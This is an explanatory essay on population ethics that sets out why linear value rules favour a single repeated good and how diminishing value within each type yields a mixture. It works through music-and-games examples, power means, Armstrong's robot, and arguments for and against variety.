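# Diminishing value for each type of outcome, and the problem of deciding what counts as a type

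## Why adding up value favours a single type of good

Some rules for judging how good a possible world is give diminishing value to each type of outcome. Under such a rule, the first pieces of music in a world add a great deal of value and the ten-billionth adds very little, but the first games still add a great deal because they are a different type of good. If value simply adds up instead, the best world that a given stock of resources can produce generally contains one kind of good, repeated as often as the resources allow. Philosophers working on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes and kinds, are interested in diminishing value because it avoids this odd result. To apply it, however, somebody must first decide which goods count as the same type, and different decisions lead to different best worlds.

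### Valuing rules and budgets

A valuing rule assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An outcome can be as small as an evening or as large as the whole future. The most familiar such rule is total utilitarianism, which scores a world by adding up the wellbeing of everyone in it.

The numbers must show how much better one future is than another, not just which is better, and gambles can be used to define this. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from a research group that studies the long-run future, sets the value of human extinction at 0 and compares other futures using coin flips. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is better than the second for certain. This method works only for moral views that can rank every pair of gambles and meet a few consistency conditions, so it excludes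 views on which some worlds can't be compared.

A resource budget is the amount of a resource, such as money, energy, matter or computing time, that someone can divide among different uses. In *Consumer Choice*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, the budget is an income I. A shopper who spends all of it on two goods must satisfy P<sub>A</sub>A + P<sub>B</sub>B = I, where A and B are the quantities bought and P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are their prices. The same equation applies to a civilisation dividing up the energy of a star, with the budget and prices measured in energy instead of money.

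A linear rule gives each further unit of a good the same value as the last. For two goods, the rule is V = αA + βB, where α and β are fixed. Oregon State University teaches students to find the best purchase under such a rule by comparing just two cases. Spending the whole budget I on A gives a value of αI/P<sub>A</sub>, and spending it all on B gives βI/P<sub>B</sub>, where P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the prices. Someone who likes Coke and Pepsi equally buys only Coke if Coke costs $1 and Pepsi costs $1.50. Economists call this a corner solution, because the best purchase is at a corner of the graph, where the budget line meets an axis. An interior solution contains some of both goods.

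Under a linear rule, a buyer does best by spending the entire budget on the good with the most value per dollar, which need not be the cheapest. A Macmillan microeconomics textbook gives the example of Greg, who has $240 and can afford either twelve mystery novels at $20 each or two Bluetooth speakers at $120 each. He does best with two speakers and no novels. If his values are linear, this happens whenever one speaker is worth more to him than six novels.

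### Music and games

Suppose somebody has 100 units of resources and two uses for them. One unit yields 1.0 unit of value if it goes to music and 0.9 if it goes to games. Write m for the resources in music and g for the resources in games, so that m + g = 100. The linear rule then gives

V = 1.0m + 0.9g = 100 − 0.1g.

Moving a unit from music to games lowers V by 0.1, however much music there is already. The best choice is therefore g = 0, with all 100 units in music. This would be true even if games yielded 0.999 per unit, because the formula would then be V = 100 − 0.001g.

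| Music / games | Value if games yield 0.9 | Value if games yield 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 / 10 | 99 | 99.99 |
| 50 / 50 | 95 | 99.95 |
| 0 / 100 | 90 | 99.9 |

In the right-hand column, an even split loses one twentieth of a unit out of 100, too little to notice in practice, but the optimum still contains no games. At a yield of exactly 1.0 every split ties, and at 1.001 the whole budget goes to games. Whatever the yield, a mixture never beats both all-or-nothing options. A bigger budget doesn't change this, since even a trillion units would all go to one good.

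Real shoppers seldom spend everything on one good. As the Macmillan textbook observes, the first little bit of a good usually brings the most benefit, so people tend to want at least some of each thing. This is a fact about one person's enjoyment, and a total utilitarian can accept it entirely. A second concert does less for a tired listener, so it should go to somebody else. With enough fresh listeners, or the means to create more of them, every unit of resources spent on music can keep yielding 1.0. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* makes the same distinction between the falling usefulness of most goods at familiar scales and the value of the final result, which does not fall on a linear view.

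### From one budget to the whole future

The same reasoning applies to any number of possible uses. On a linear view, Forethought explains, each parcel of resources adds to the total independently of the others, at least at large enough scales. The arrangement that is best for one parcel is therefore best for all of them, and the best possible future repeats it as many times as possible. Two arrangements could tie exactly, but Forethought considers this unlikely.

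The winning arrangement could be anything from a planet with a long, complicated history to a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The small version is called hedonium. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Hedonium* traces the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman and defines it as the arrangement of resources that produces the most pleasurable experience. People who talk of "tiling the universe with hedonium" usually mean it as a criticism.

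The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem in *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft that grew out of joint work with Christian Tarsney. A monoculture is a world made up almost entirely of copies of one type. MacAskill argues that nearly all existing theories of population ethics lead to a monoculture, including some that don't add up value. For example, a theory that ranks worlds by average wellbeing also favours replacing every life with a copy of the best one. Adding up value is the simplest way to reach this result and the easiest to show with numbers.

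How much a linear rule penalises variety depends on the gap between the best use of resources and the rest. Music and games are close in value, so mixing them loses little. Forethought expects the real gaps to be far wider, with value per unit of resources following a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases lie enormously far above the others, as with personal wealth or citations of scientific papers. If games yielded only 0.1 per unit to music's 1, an even split would score 55, against 100 for music alone. The evidence for such gaps is mostly analogy. The essay also cites a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though remembered intensity is a loose guide to value. The corner solution requires only that there be some gap, however small.

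### Copying and searching

For most of history, nobody could have acted on this conclusion. People cannot copy a contented listener, and Forethought's draft on saturation points out that institutions have tended to make people worse off when they tried to enforce uniformity. So people hardly ever faced a choice between a varied world and a uniform but happier one.

Digital minds would change that. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, start from the fact that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. A human baby takes nine months and then needs raising, but an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully formed copy of the newest edition. A population of such minds could outgrow humanity in a fraction of a human lifetime. They also use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient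 at turning resources into wellbeing. They argue in part that boredom and tolerance, which wear down human pleasures, are products of evolution that a designer could weaken. The usual reason for varying one's pleasures would then be much weaker, even within a single life.

Before a good can be copied in large quantities, an optimizer has to find it. An optimizer is any agent or process, human or artificial, that searches for the outcome with the highest score under a given rule. A committee comparing ten proposals will probably miss a difference of one part in a thousand, and may fund both music and games out of habit or courtesy. An optimizer that can measure and compare billions of designs for minds and experiences would find the difference and, under a linear rule, put all resources into the highest-scoring design. The stronger the search, the closer the result comes to containing only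 one type of good.

How soon any of this could matter is very uncertain. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one will have been created by 2030, and a 65% chance by 2100. If the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median forecast was that all digital minds together would match a billion humans in capacity for wellbeing within five years of its creation. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already find digital minds likely or important, so these figures may well be too high.

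In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts AI systems that have observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they are conscious. On that looser definition there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty range of several orders of magnitude. A single model on a single cluster of chips might serve as a virtual friend to a hundred different people, and Shiller aims to count that as a hundred individuals, as the users would. This matters for copying because the hundred may not be different minds in any sense relevant to variety.

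### Diminishing returns and the choice of types

The obvious way to keep a rule from ending at a corner is to replace the straight line with a curve that flattens. Mathematicians call such a curve concave. A function f is concave if, for any two inputs x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y).

Geometrically, a straight line between two points on the graph never rises above the graph. A linear function also meets this condition, so diminishing returns require the strict version, with > in place of ≥ whenever x and y differ and t is neither 0 nor 1. Forethought's draft uses f(x) = x/(x + 1) in a simplified example. The first unit of input raises the output from 0 to 0.5, and the next two units together raise it only to 0.75. The output never reaches 1, though some concave functions, such as the square root, grow without limit.

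A type is a class of goods, experiences or lives that a rule counts together when it applies diminishing returns, and an instance is one member of that class. If music is a type, one person's hour listening to a string quartet is an instance. In the Forethought draft, the type of an experience depends on qualities such as its emotional tone, its complexity, the senses involved and what it is about. It does not depend on how good the experience is for the person who has it, so two instances of one type can differ in wellbeing.

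The remedy is to total the music and the games separately, apply a concave function to each total, and add the two results. Each further unit of music then adds less than the one before, while the first unit of games still adds its full amount. If the function is concave enough, the next unit of resources eventually does more good in games, even though games are the less efficient use, so the best spending plan includes both. Not everyone thinks the linear answer needs a remedy. MacAskill, replying to comments on *The Saturation View*, reports that a number of readers regard a world of identical copies as the best possible future.

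The remedy assumes that music and games are separate types, but nothing in the arithmetic supports that assumption. Someone could just as well list opera and jazz separately, or group music and games together as entertainment. The world would be the same in each case, but different totals would go into the concave function, so the best use of the 100 units could change. MacAskill considers two experiences that differ only in the shade of a background object, and would treat the second almost exactly like a repeat of the first. A rule that counted only perfect duplicates as the same type would put them in two types. The Forethought draft leaves open whether any independent notion of similarity could settle which experiences share a type. For now, it treats types as mathematical structure used to produce a plausible ranking of worlds.

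## How diminishing returns within each type produce a mixture

Suppose again that somebody divides 100 units of resources between music, where each unit yields 1.0, and games, where each yields 0.9. If m units go to music and g to games, applying a concave function f to each type's total and adding the results gives

V = f(m) + f(0.9g).

For any number of types, write b<sub>i</sub> for the resources spent on type i and e<sub>i</sub> for its efficiency, the amount of the good that one unit of resources produces. The task is to maximise

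V = f(e<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub>) + f(e<sub>2</sub>b<sub>2</sub>) + … + f(e<sub>n</sub>b<sub>n</sub>)

while the b's add up to a fixed budget B and none of them falls below zero. The sum has one term per type, so a different division into types gives a different sum.

### Equal value at the margin

Let f(x) = 2√x and start with the whole budget in music, for a value of 20. Moving one unit of resources to games lowers the value of the music by 0.10 and raises the value of the games from 0 to 1.90. Moving a second unit adds only 0.79 to the value of the games, which is still more than the music loses. Each further move gains less and loses more, until another move would lose as much as it gained.

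To find that point exactly, write f′(x) for the slope of f at x. A small extra amount of resources δ spent on type i produces e<sub>i</sub>δ more of the good, and so adds about e<sub>i</sub>f′(e<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>)δ to the value of the world. If this figure is higher for music than for games, shifting resources to music improves the world, and the reverse holds too. At an interior mixture, where every type gets something, no such shift can help, so

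e<sub>i</sub>f′(e<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>) = λ for every type i,

where λ is the value of one more unit of budget. Because f is strictly concave, each type's slope falls as the type gets more resources. Any larger shift away from the balanced split therefore loses more than it gains, and the balanced split is the best of all. Hermann Gossen published the same condition for shoppers in 1854: the last dollar spent on each good should bring the same benefit.

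A type gets nothing if even its first unit of resources would add too little, that is, if e<sub>i</sub>f′(0) is no more than λ. Whether the best world leaves out any type therefore depends on the slope of f at zero.

### How fast the value falls

A convenient family of curves has a single adjustable number η (eta), which must be above zero:

f(x) = x<sup>1−η</sup>/(1 − η), or the natural logarithm of x when η = 1.

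The slope of every curve in the family is x<sup>−η</sup>. A larger η means that the value of further units falls faster, and as η approaches zero the curve straightens into the linear rule. Putting this slope into the optimality condition gives

e<sub>i</sub>(e<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>)<sup>−η</sup> = λ, and so b<sub>i</sub> = λ<sup>−1/η</sup> e<sub>i</sub><sup>(1−η)/η</sup>.

The factor λ<sup>−1/η</sup> is the same for every type, so the resources a type receives are proportional to its efficiency raised to the power (1 − η)/η. Music has an efficiency of 1, so the result is always 1. For games, the result is 0.9 raised to the same power, which gives the middle column of the table below. The last column repeats the calculation for games with an efficiency of only 0.1.

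| η | Music / games if games yield 0.9 | Music / games if games yield 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.997 / 0.003 | 100 / almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 72.1 / 27.9 | 100 / almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 52.6 / 47.4 | 90.9 / 9.1 |
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 2 | 48.7 / 51.3 | 24.0 / 76.0 |
| Without limit | 47.4 / 52.6 | 9.1 / 90.9 |

At η = 1 the split is even no matter how inefficient games are. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so log(0.9g) = log 0.9 + log g, and the efficiency only adds a constant that doesn't depend on g. An even split loses little output when the two goods are close in efficiency, but it loses almost half of the possible output when games yield only 0.1.

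When η is above 1, the less efficient good gets more resources. Games are harder to produce than music, so an even split of resources yields fewer of them, and their marginal value is then high enough to outweigh the lower efficiency. As η increases, the best split approaches equal amounts of the two goods, with 47.4 units of music and 0.9 × 52.6 = 47.4 units of games.

Economists use the same formula in different notation. In *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* (2026), a shopper divides income among groups of goods, and each group's share depends on its price raised to the power 1 − σ, where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily the shopper replaces one group with another. Substituting 1/e for price and 1/η for σ gives the rule above. The paper also shows that a seller who raises a price receives less of the shopper's money if σ is above 1 (η below 1) and more if σ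 is below 1. Likewise, under a valuing rule with η above 1, a type that becomes harder to produce draws resources away from the others.

One way to choose η is to ask how much of a plentiful good is worth giving up for a scarce one. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives this exchange rate for people's utilities, using the same family of curves under the name α-fairness. By the same formula, in a world with 80 units of music and 20 of games, one more unit of games is worth 4<sup>η</sup> units of music, which is 1.15 units at η = 0.1, 2 at η = 0.5, 4 at η = 1 and 16 at η = 2. These rates hold for small trades, since each trade changes the ratio of music to games.

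There is also a formal argument for η = 1. Maximising the sum of logarithms gives the solution that John Nash derived from axioms for bargaining between two people, and engineers often use it to share network bandwidth and time traffic signals. But Nash's derivation makes the strong assumption that nobody can compare one party's units of utility with the other's. Someone who has already rated music at 1.0 and games at 0.9 on a common scale has rejected the analogous assumption for goods, and would need another reason to choose the logarithm.

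### Power means and missing types

The same family appears in other fields as the power mean, a type of average. For amounts x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, it is

M<sub>p</sub> = ((x<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + x<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>)/n)<sup>1/p</sup>,

with the geometric mean filling the gap at p = 0. If p = 1 − η, the split that maximises the power mean also maximises the sum of the f's, because each quantity rises whenever the other does. The two can still disagree about gambles. Take p = 0.5, and compare the present world with a coin flip between four times as much of everything and nothing at all. Under the sum of square roots these are equally good. Under the power mean the coin flip is worth twice as much, because quadrupling every amount quadruples the mean.

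The next table gives the power mean for an even split of the budget, a split that leaves one unit of resources for games, and a budget spent entirely on music.

| p | 50 music, 45 games | 99 music, 0.9 games | 100 music, no games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 47.50 | 49.95 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 47.47 | 29.7 | 25 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 47.43 | 9.4 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 47.37 | 1.8 | 0 |
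| −∞ (minimum) | 45 | 0.9 | 0 |

Lowering p never raises the mean, as *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) notes in a study of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) with several goals. The first column barely changes until p is far below zero, because the two amounts are close. In the last column, the score is exactly zero at p = 0 and below.

The geometric mean (p = 0) multiplies the amounts together, so a single zero makes it zero. For negative p, x<sup>p</sup> grows without limit as x approaches zero, and raising the average to the negative power 1/p then brings the mean to zero. In both cases, f is minus infinity for the missing type. When p is between 0 and 1, a missing type contributes zero, and the other types keep their value. If a world has equal amounts of 999 types and none of the thousandth, its power mean at p = 0.5 is 0.2% lower than if it had the same amount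 of all thousand, while at p = 0 it is zero.

This makes p at or below zero hard to accept as a rule for whole worlds. Presumably, every world so far has lacked some possible kind of good experience, so all of them would score the same, whether they lacked one type or nearly all. Adding more of the goods they do contain would never raise their score. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* avoids the problem by defining the family only for strictly positive amounts. The problem could also matter in training language models. *Projection Optimization* (2025) combines several reward functions for a model's answers using a weighted power mean, with p at most 1. If p is zero or negative, an answer that scores zero on one objective gets no credit for the rest.

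The blog post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* shows how differently a costly good fares at the two ends of the family. In its example, an AI agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on variables that humans may care about, and each variable rises with the square root of the money spent on it. If the agent maximises the average of five equally cheap variables, it spends 200 on each, and each reaches about 14. "Stiff" variables need 40 times the investment to reach the same level. In a simulation where the agent maximises the average of all the variables humans might care about, it leaves the stiff ones barely above zero.

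This follows from the formula, which makes resources proportional to efficiency when it uses square roots (η = 0.5). A stiff variable therefore gets one fortieth of the resources of an ordinary one that is just as likely to matter, and reaches one fortieth of its level. When the post replaces the average with the minimum, a stiff variable that is certain to matter needs 40 times the resources of an ordinary one. When there are few stiff variables, the agent then gambles that none of them matters, but when there are about 40 or more, it raises them all. The post presents this as suitably cautious, but the minimum can also use most of a budget on whatever is hardest to produce.

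### Curves with a finite slope at zero

Every curve in the power family has an infinite slope at zero. A small enough amount of a missing type therefore adds more value per unit than more of a type already present, so the best world contains every type, though perhaps some only in tiny amounts. Other concave functions have a finite slope at zero, so the best world can still be a corner solution.

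One is f(x) = x/(x + 1), whose slope is 1/(x + 1)<sup>2</sup>. Resources spent on music start by adding value at a rate of 1, and the first resources spent on games add it at a rate of 0.9. Games become worth funding only after the rate for music has fallen to 0.9, which requires

1/(m + 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.9, or m = 1/√0.9 − 1 ≈ 0.054.

Any budget below about 0.054 goes entirely to music. Above that, the mixture changes with the size of the budget, which never happens in the power family.

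| Budget | Share for music | Share for games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 24% |
| 1 | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| 2.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 48.7% | 51.3% |

At a budget of 100, the split is almost the same as for η = 2, because x/(x + 1) is close to 1 − 1/x for large x, and −1/x is the η = 2 curve. The formula x/(x + 1) therefore behaves like the linear rule when the budget is small and favours the less efficient good when it is large.

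A corner, where some types get nothing, can appear even when value has no ceiling. TU Berlin's *KKT Conditions and Water-Filling*, a teaching page, covers how to divide a transmitter's power among several channels. Each channel's data rate grows without limit as log(1 + x), where x is its signal strength relative to the noise, yet the best division gives no power to channels that are poor enough. Using log(1 + x) for music and games gives the same pattern, with budgets below about 0.11 going entirely to music. Adding 1 inside the logarithm makes a missing type score zero instead of minus infinity, but it also allows the best world to leave some types out.

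A budget of 0.054 can be large, because the unit is arbitrary. In x/(x + 1), one unit is the amount of a good that brings its type halfway to the ceiling. If a type needs k units to get halfway, the curve is x/(x + k) and the threshold becomes 0.054k. Forethought suggests that it might take 10<sup>36</sup> copies to get halfway. On this curve, music would then receive the resources for about 5 × 10<sup>34</sup> copies before games received anything.

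The threshold also depends on how sharply the curve bends. The default version of MacAskill's Saturation View, which adds spillover between similar types to this basic scheme, uses what the draft calls soft saturation: value rises almost in a straight line until there are very many similar instances. The draft's example is

φ(x) = x/(1 + x<sup>k</sup>)<sup>1/k</sup>,

where k now controls how late the curve bends. With k = 1 it is the curve already discussed. With k = 10 it stays linear to within about one part in 10,000 even halfway to the ceiling. Its slope is (1 + x<sup>k</sup>)<sup>−(k+1)/k</sup>, and setting this equal to 0.9 puts the threshold at a budget of about 0.79. By then music has reached 79% of its maximum value, compared with 5% for the earlier curve. If games yield only 0.1, music reaches 99% of its maximum before games get anything.

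MacAskill accepts the small-scale result. According to Forethought's replies to readers, a planner on this view starts with the experience that has the most wellbeing per unit of resources, and an exact copy then adds almost as much value as the original. The draft compares adding up wellbeing to Newtonian physics, which is accurate except in extreme conditions. But for someone who thinks that even a small world is worse for containing only one kind of experience, the rule fails to produce the diversity it was meant to secure there, because the value curve is nearly straight at the start.

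### Why the curve must apply within types

It might seem simpler to leave types out and apply a concave function to the total value of the world. For music and games this would give

V = f(m + 0.9g) = f(100 − 0.1g).

Since f always rises with its input, V is highest when g = 0. With a square root, music alone scores 10 and an even split scores 9.75. The marginal value of resources is f′(total) in music and 0.9f′(total) in games. Both fall as the total grows, but their ratio stays the same, so they never become equal. The curve does make a planner cautious about risk, but a cautious planner still puts all resources into music. Under the square root, for example, a guaranteed total of 150 beats an even chance of 400 or nothing, although the gamble's average is 200.

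Applying the curve to each individual life also fails to produce a mixture. Prioritarian philosophers do something like this, so that a given benefit counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Suppose that each unit of resources supports one life, with wellbeing of 1.0 in a life of music and 0.9 in a life of games. Taking the square root of each life's wellbeing raises the score for a life of games to 0.95 and leaves a life of music at 1.0. A hundred lives of music therefore still score 100, while an even split scores 97.4.

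In both cases the rule does not depend on which lives resemble each other. Forethought makes the general point that if only levels of wellbeing matter, a world of varied lives has the same value as a world of identical lives with the same levels, so variety itself adds no value. A rule that favours a mixture therefore needs a separate total for each type.

### Curves with and without a ceiling

The difference between a curve with a ceiling and one without becomes clear when a monoculture has far more resources than a mixed world. For example, we can ask how much music alone would be as good as the best mixture that 100 units of resources can produce when games yield 0.9.

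| Curve for each type | Music alone needed to match the best mixture |
|---|---|
| 2√x | 190 units |
| log(1 + x) | about 2,345 units |
| x/(x + 1) | no amount is enough |

On the last curve, music can never contribute more than 1, and the mixture scores 1.96. A ceiling on each type therefore means that more of one type can't make up for lost variety, whereas on the other two curves a large enough amount of a single type scores higher than the mixture. Curves with η above 1 also have a ceiling, but a type's value falls without limit as the type disappears.

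A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked what justifies a hard ceiling when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns. The reader pointed out that the choice affects the repugnant conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any population of excellent lives. If n such lives would outweigh a utopia when value adds up linearly, something like 10<sup>n</sup> would outweigh it under a logarithm. The reader also thought that, from an impartial point of view, a new happy person is good no matter how many similar people exist. Under a strictly rising curve with a ceiling, the new person still makes the world better, but such improvements can't add up to an unlimited amount.

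MacAskill argues for a ceiling on value mainly because it limits which gambles are worth taking. If the best possible world has value V<sub>max</sub> and an empty world has value 0, then a guaranteed outcome worth V beats any gamble that offers a chance smaller than V/V<sub>max</sub> of something better and otherwise nothing. With two types and the curve x/(x + 1), V<sub>max</sub> is 2, so the mixture worth 1.96 is better than any gamble with less than about a 98% chance of success, however large the prize. Without a ceiling, a big enough prize would make even a tiny chance of winning it worth taking. The drawback is that a world close to the ceiling has almost nothing left to gain. Capping the value of each type caps the value of the whole world only if the caps add up to a finite amount.

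### Armstrong's robot and the problem of finding the curve

Diminishing returns can also stop a machine from settling on one goal when it is unsure what people want. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot on a short row of squares. Each turn it can move one square left or right, or stay. The robot thinks there is a 50.1% chance that it should earn 1 point for each turn on the left-hand square, and a 49.9% chance that it should earn the point on the right-hand square instead. It never learns which is true. To maximise its expected score, it goes left and stays there for ever. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises for it.

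Armstrong then makes the points on each square diminish very slowly. After n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log(n) + 1) instead of 1. With natural logarithms, this is 0.30 after ten turns, 0.13 after a thousand and 0.07 after a million. The robot also discounts future points a little, because no plan would be best without a discount. The best plan then visits both squares infinitely often, whatever the discount rate and however lopsided the odds, as long as both goals have nonzero probability.

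The left-hand reward shrinks towards zero while the right-hand reward stays the same, so the robot must at some point do better by moving right, even after counting the discount and the turns lost in crossing. The right-hand reward then starts to shrink while the left-hand one stays at its last value, so the robot eventually returns. Armstrong suggests that people fear the single-minded robot because their own values diminish in a similar way, so that twice as much friendship does not make up for having no fun.

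The example differs from music and games in that the probabilities multiply the value the curve gives for each square, whereas efficiency changes the amount that goes into the curve. With a logarithmic curve and odds of 50.1 to 49.9, the best split of a budget is therefore 50.1 to 49.9 rather than an even one.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, an anonymous reader objected that the exact shape of the diminishing returns may be hard to infer. A wrong rate could bring back a milder version of the original problem, and averaging over several candidate curves might let the curve that diminishes most slowly dominate. The music-and-games example illustrates the second problem. Suppose a planner gives equal credence to the linear rule and to 2√x, and maximises the average of the two scores. With 100 units of resources, about 80 go to music and 20 to games. As the budget grows, the amount for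 games approaches but never exceeds 90 units, so games would get less than 0.01% of a budget of a million units.

Armstrong replied that the designer should rescale the candidates so that the slow ones do not dominate. One way is to divide each candidate's score by the highest score it allows, which in this example moves the split from 80/20 to about 62/38. Armstrong concedes in the post that every standard method of rescaling introduces small distortions of its own. A planner who doesn't know the true curve would also have to choose among these methods, and the choice would affect how much of each good the best world contains.

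## Arguments for and against diminishing value within a type

A rule that applies diminishing value separately to each type recommends a mixture, but this counts in its favour only if a varied world is better than a uniform one. MacAskill tests this by comparing two imaginary worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and almost no two are alike in body, personality, interests or accomplishments. The best life is only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but all are exact copies of the best-off person in Variety and live through the same history.

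MacAskill judges Variety to be the better world. Forethought's draft on saturation states the underlying principle, the Value of Variety, more cautiously. It says that, other things equal, a world with many different kinds of excellent life is better than one where an equally large population all live the same excellent life. Other things are not equal in the example, because Homogeneity contains more wellbeing, so someone could accept the principle and still think Homogeneity is better.

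### A proof that favours the uniform world

Most theories of population ethics rank Homogeneity higher, since it has more total and average wellbeing and is perfectly equal. MacAskill shows that two widely accepted principles together imply this ranking.

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second and someone is better off, then the first world is better.
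- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, then they are equally good.

A two-person example shows how the proof works. Variety contains a musician with a wellbeing of 9 and a chess player with a wellbeing of 10. Raising the musician's wellbeing to 10 and changing nothing else produces a world MacAskill calls Variety*, which is better than Variety by Pareto. Homogeneity contains two identical chess players, each with a wellbeing of 10. It has the same wellbeing levels as Variety*, so the two worlds are equally good by Anonymity. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

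Under a rule with types, the first step holds but the second fails. If a type with total wellbeing x contributes 2√x to the score, Variety scores 6 + 6.32 = 12.32 and Variety* scores 12.65. Homogeneity scores only 8.94 because all 20 units of wellbeing belong to one type. MacAskill therefore restricts Anonymity to worlds that match in types as well as in levels of wellbeing.

The Pareto principle also needs a restriction, because a person's life can change type. Turning the musician into a second chess player raises that person's wellbeing from 9 to 10 and harms nobody, yet the score falls from 12.32 to 8.94. MacAskill's version of the principle applies only when everyone's type stays the same. He compares this to valuing the natural environment for its own sake. Anyone who does so thinks that a world can become slightly better for everyone and still become worse overall.

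### Reasons for valuing variety

In one thought experiment, a moment of love or creative insight is so wonderful that people today would give up years of ordinary happiness to have it. Another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so a civilisation repeats that one almost endlessly and nobody ever experiences the first. MacAskill regards this as a tremendous loss. Forethought's draft connects this reaction to the principle of plenitude, which has roots in Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz and holds that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create many kinds of worthwhile life, not only the best kind. This precedent gives weaker support than it seems to because, as MacAskill notes in Forethought's replies to readers, God's choices have no opportunity cost. God can add lesser lives without giving up better ones, but a civilisation with fixed resources has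 to choose between them.

Another argument is that some things seem to have special value the first time someone does them. Carving Michelangelo's *David* mattered more than making any of its replicas, and reaching the South Pole first was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth time. MacAskill suggests that lives and experiences may work the same way. Someone who thinks that only wellbeing matters could also explain the *David*'s special value by the new type of experience it made possible. But in these examples value seems to drop sharply between the original and the first copy, which fits a curve that bends early better than the late-bending one MacAskill prefers.

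MacAskill also asks whether people who could live for an extraordinarily long time would rather repeat their single best experience or have a wide range of wonderful ones. He thinks most would choose the range, even if the repeated experience never became boring. He extends this from one life to many using the "impartial observer" argument, which C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare also made. This argument judges an outcome by how good it would be for one person to live through every life in it.

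That argument can favour sameness too. In the comments on the forum post *Population ethics and the value of variety*, a reader discusses a version called Live Every Life Once, which places everybody's lives one after another. By this reasoning, someone who would rather keep one religion throughout a long life should prefer a world in which everyone practises the same one.

The post uses imagined cases of amnesia to separate goods whose value adds up with repetition from goods whose value doesn't. Eating the same ice cream twice, with no memory of the first time, is plausibly worth twice as much as eating it once. Watching a great film twice in this way seems less clearly worth double, and a musician who loses their memory and writes the same song again seems to have suffered something awful. If these reactions are right, different types need different curves, almost straight for ice cream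 and sharply bent for songwriting.

People may also underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating an experience. O'Brien (2019), in *Enjoy It Again*, reports seven studies with a total of 3,356 participants. In three of them, everyone first visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some participants then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. The predictions were too low, even where enjoyment had fallen. Two further studies traced the error mainly to details that people had missed the first time, and found that the error varied with the complexity of the activity. In the last two, participants accepted a drawback to avoid a repeat that would have been at least as enjoyable as the new alternative.

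These findings are a reason to distrust an immediate dislike of repetition, but they don't settle the question about a long life. A second visit to a museum differs from the first, and O'Brien's explanation is that it stays enjoyable largely because the visitor finds something new. MacAskill, by contrast, stipulates that every repetition in his example is identical and equally enjoyable. The Citizen's *You’re more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study finds* also quotes O'Brien as saying that the novel option is often the better one.

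### Balance within a life

The philosopher Thomas Hurka defends diminishing value for types of good within a single life. In *The Well-Rounded Life*, Hurka (1987) argues that a life that balances goods such as knowledge and achievement is, other things equal, better than one devoted to only one of them. He represents this with indifference graphs, which economists use to show combinations of goods that are equally valuable. Hurka (2019) describes the same structure for pleasure and knowledge, where extra knowledge has higher relative value in a life that has so far contained less knowledge than pleasure.

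Adding up concave functions gives this result for the same reason that it makes a small increase in a scarce type worth more than an equal increase in a plentiful one. If an amount x of either pleasure or knowledge has value 2√x, then in a life with nine times as much pleasure as knowledge, a small increase in knowledge adds about three times as much value as an equal increase in pleasure.

Seeking balance has practical drawbacks as well as benefits, and Hurka thinks most people live best by specialising moderately in one or a few goods rather than dividing their time evenly. His types are also very broad, so someone could accept that a scholar needs some pleasure without accepting that a second, identical scholar adds less to the world than the first.

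### Diminishing value in the number of people

Hurka had earlier proposed that the value of additional people diminishes too, though not by type. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the common thought that increases in population matter more when there are few people. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, recounts Hurka's analogy with endangered species, whose last few members people will go to great lengths to save. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng investigated a similar view in 1989. Philosophers call these variable-value views, and Greaves, in *Population axiology*, gives a standard formula:

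V = x̄ g(n),

where x̄ is average wellbeing, n is the number of people who ever live, and g is a strictly concave function that keeps rising towards a ceiling. When n is small, g is almost straight and the view behaves like total utilitarianism. When n is very large, g is almost flat and the average decides nearly everything. The formula has no place for types. Variety and Homogeneity have the same n, and Homogeneity has the higher x̄, so Homogeneity wins.

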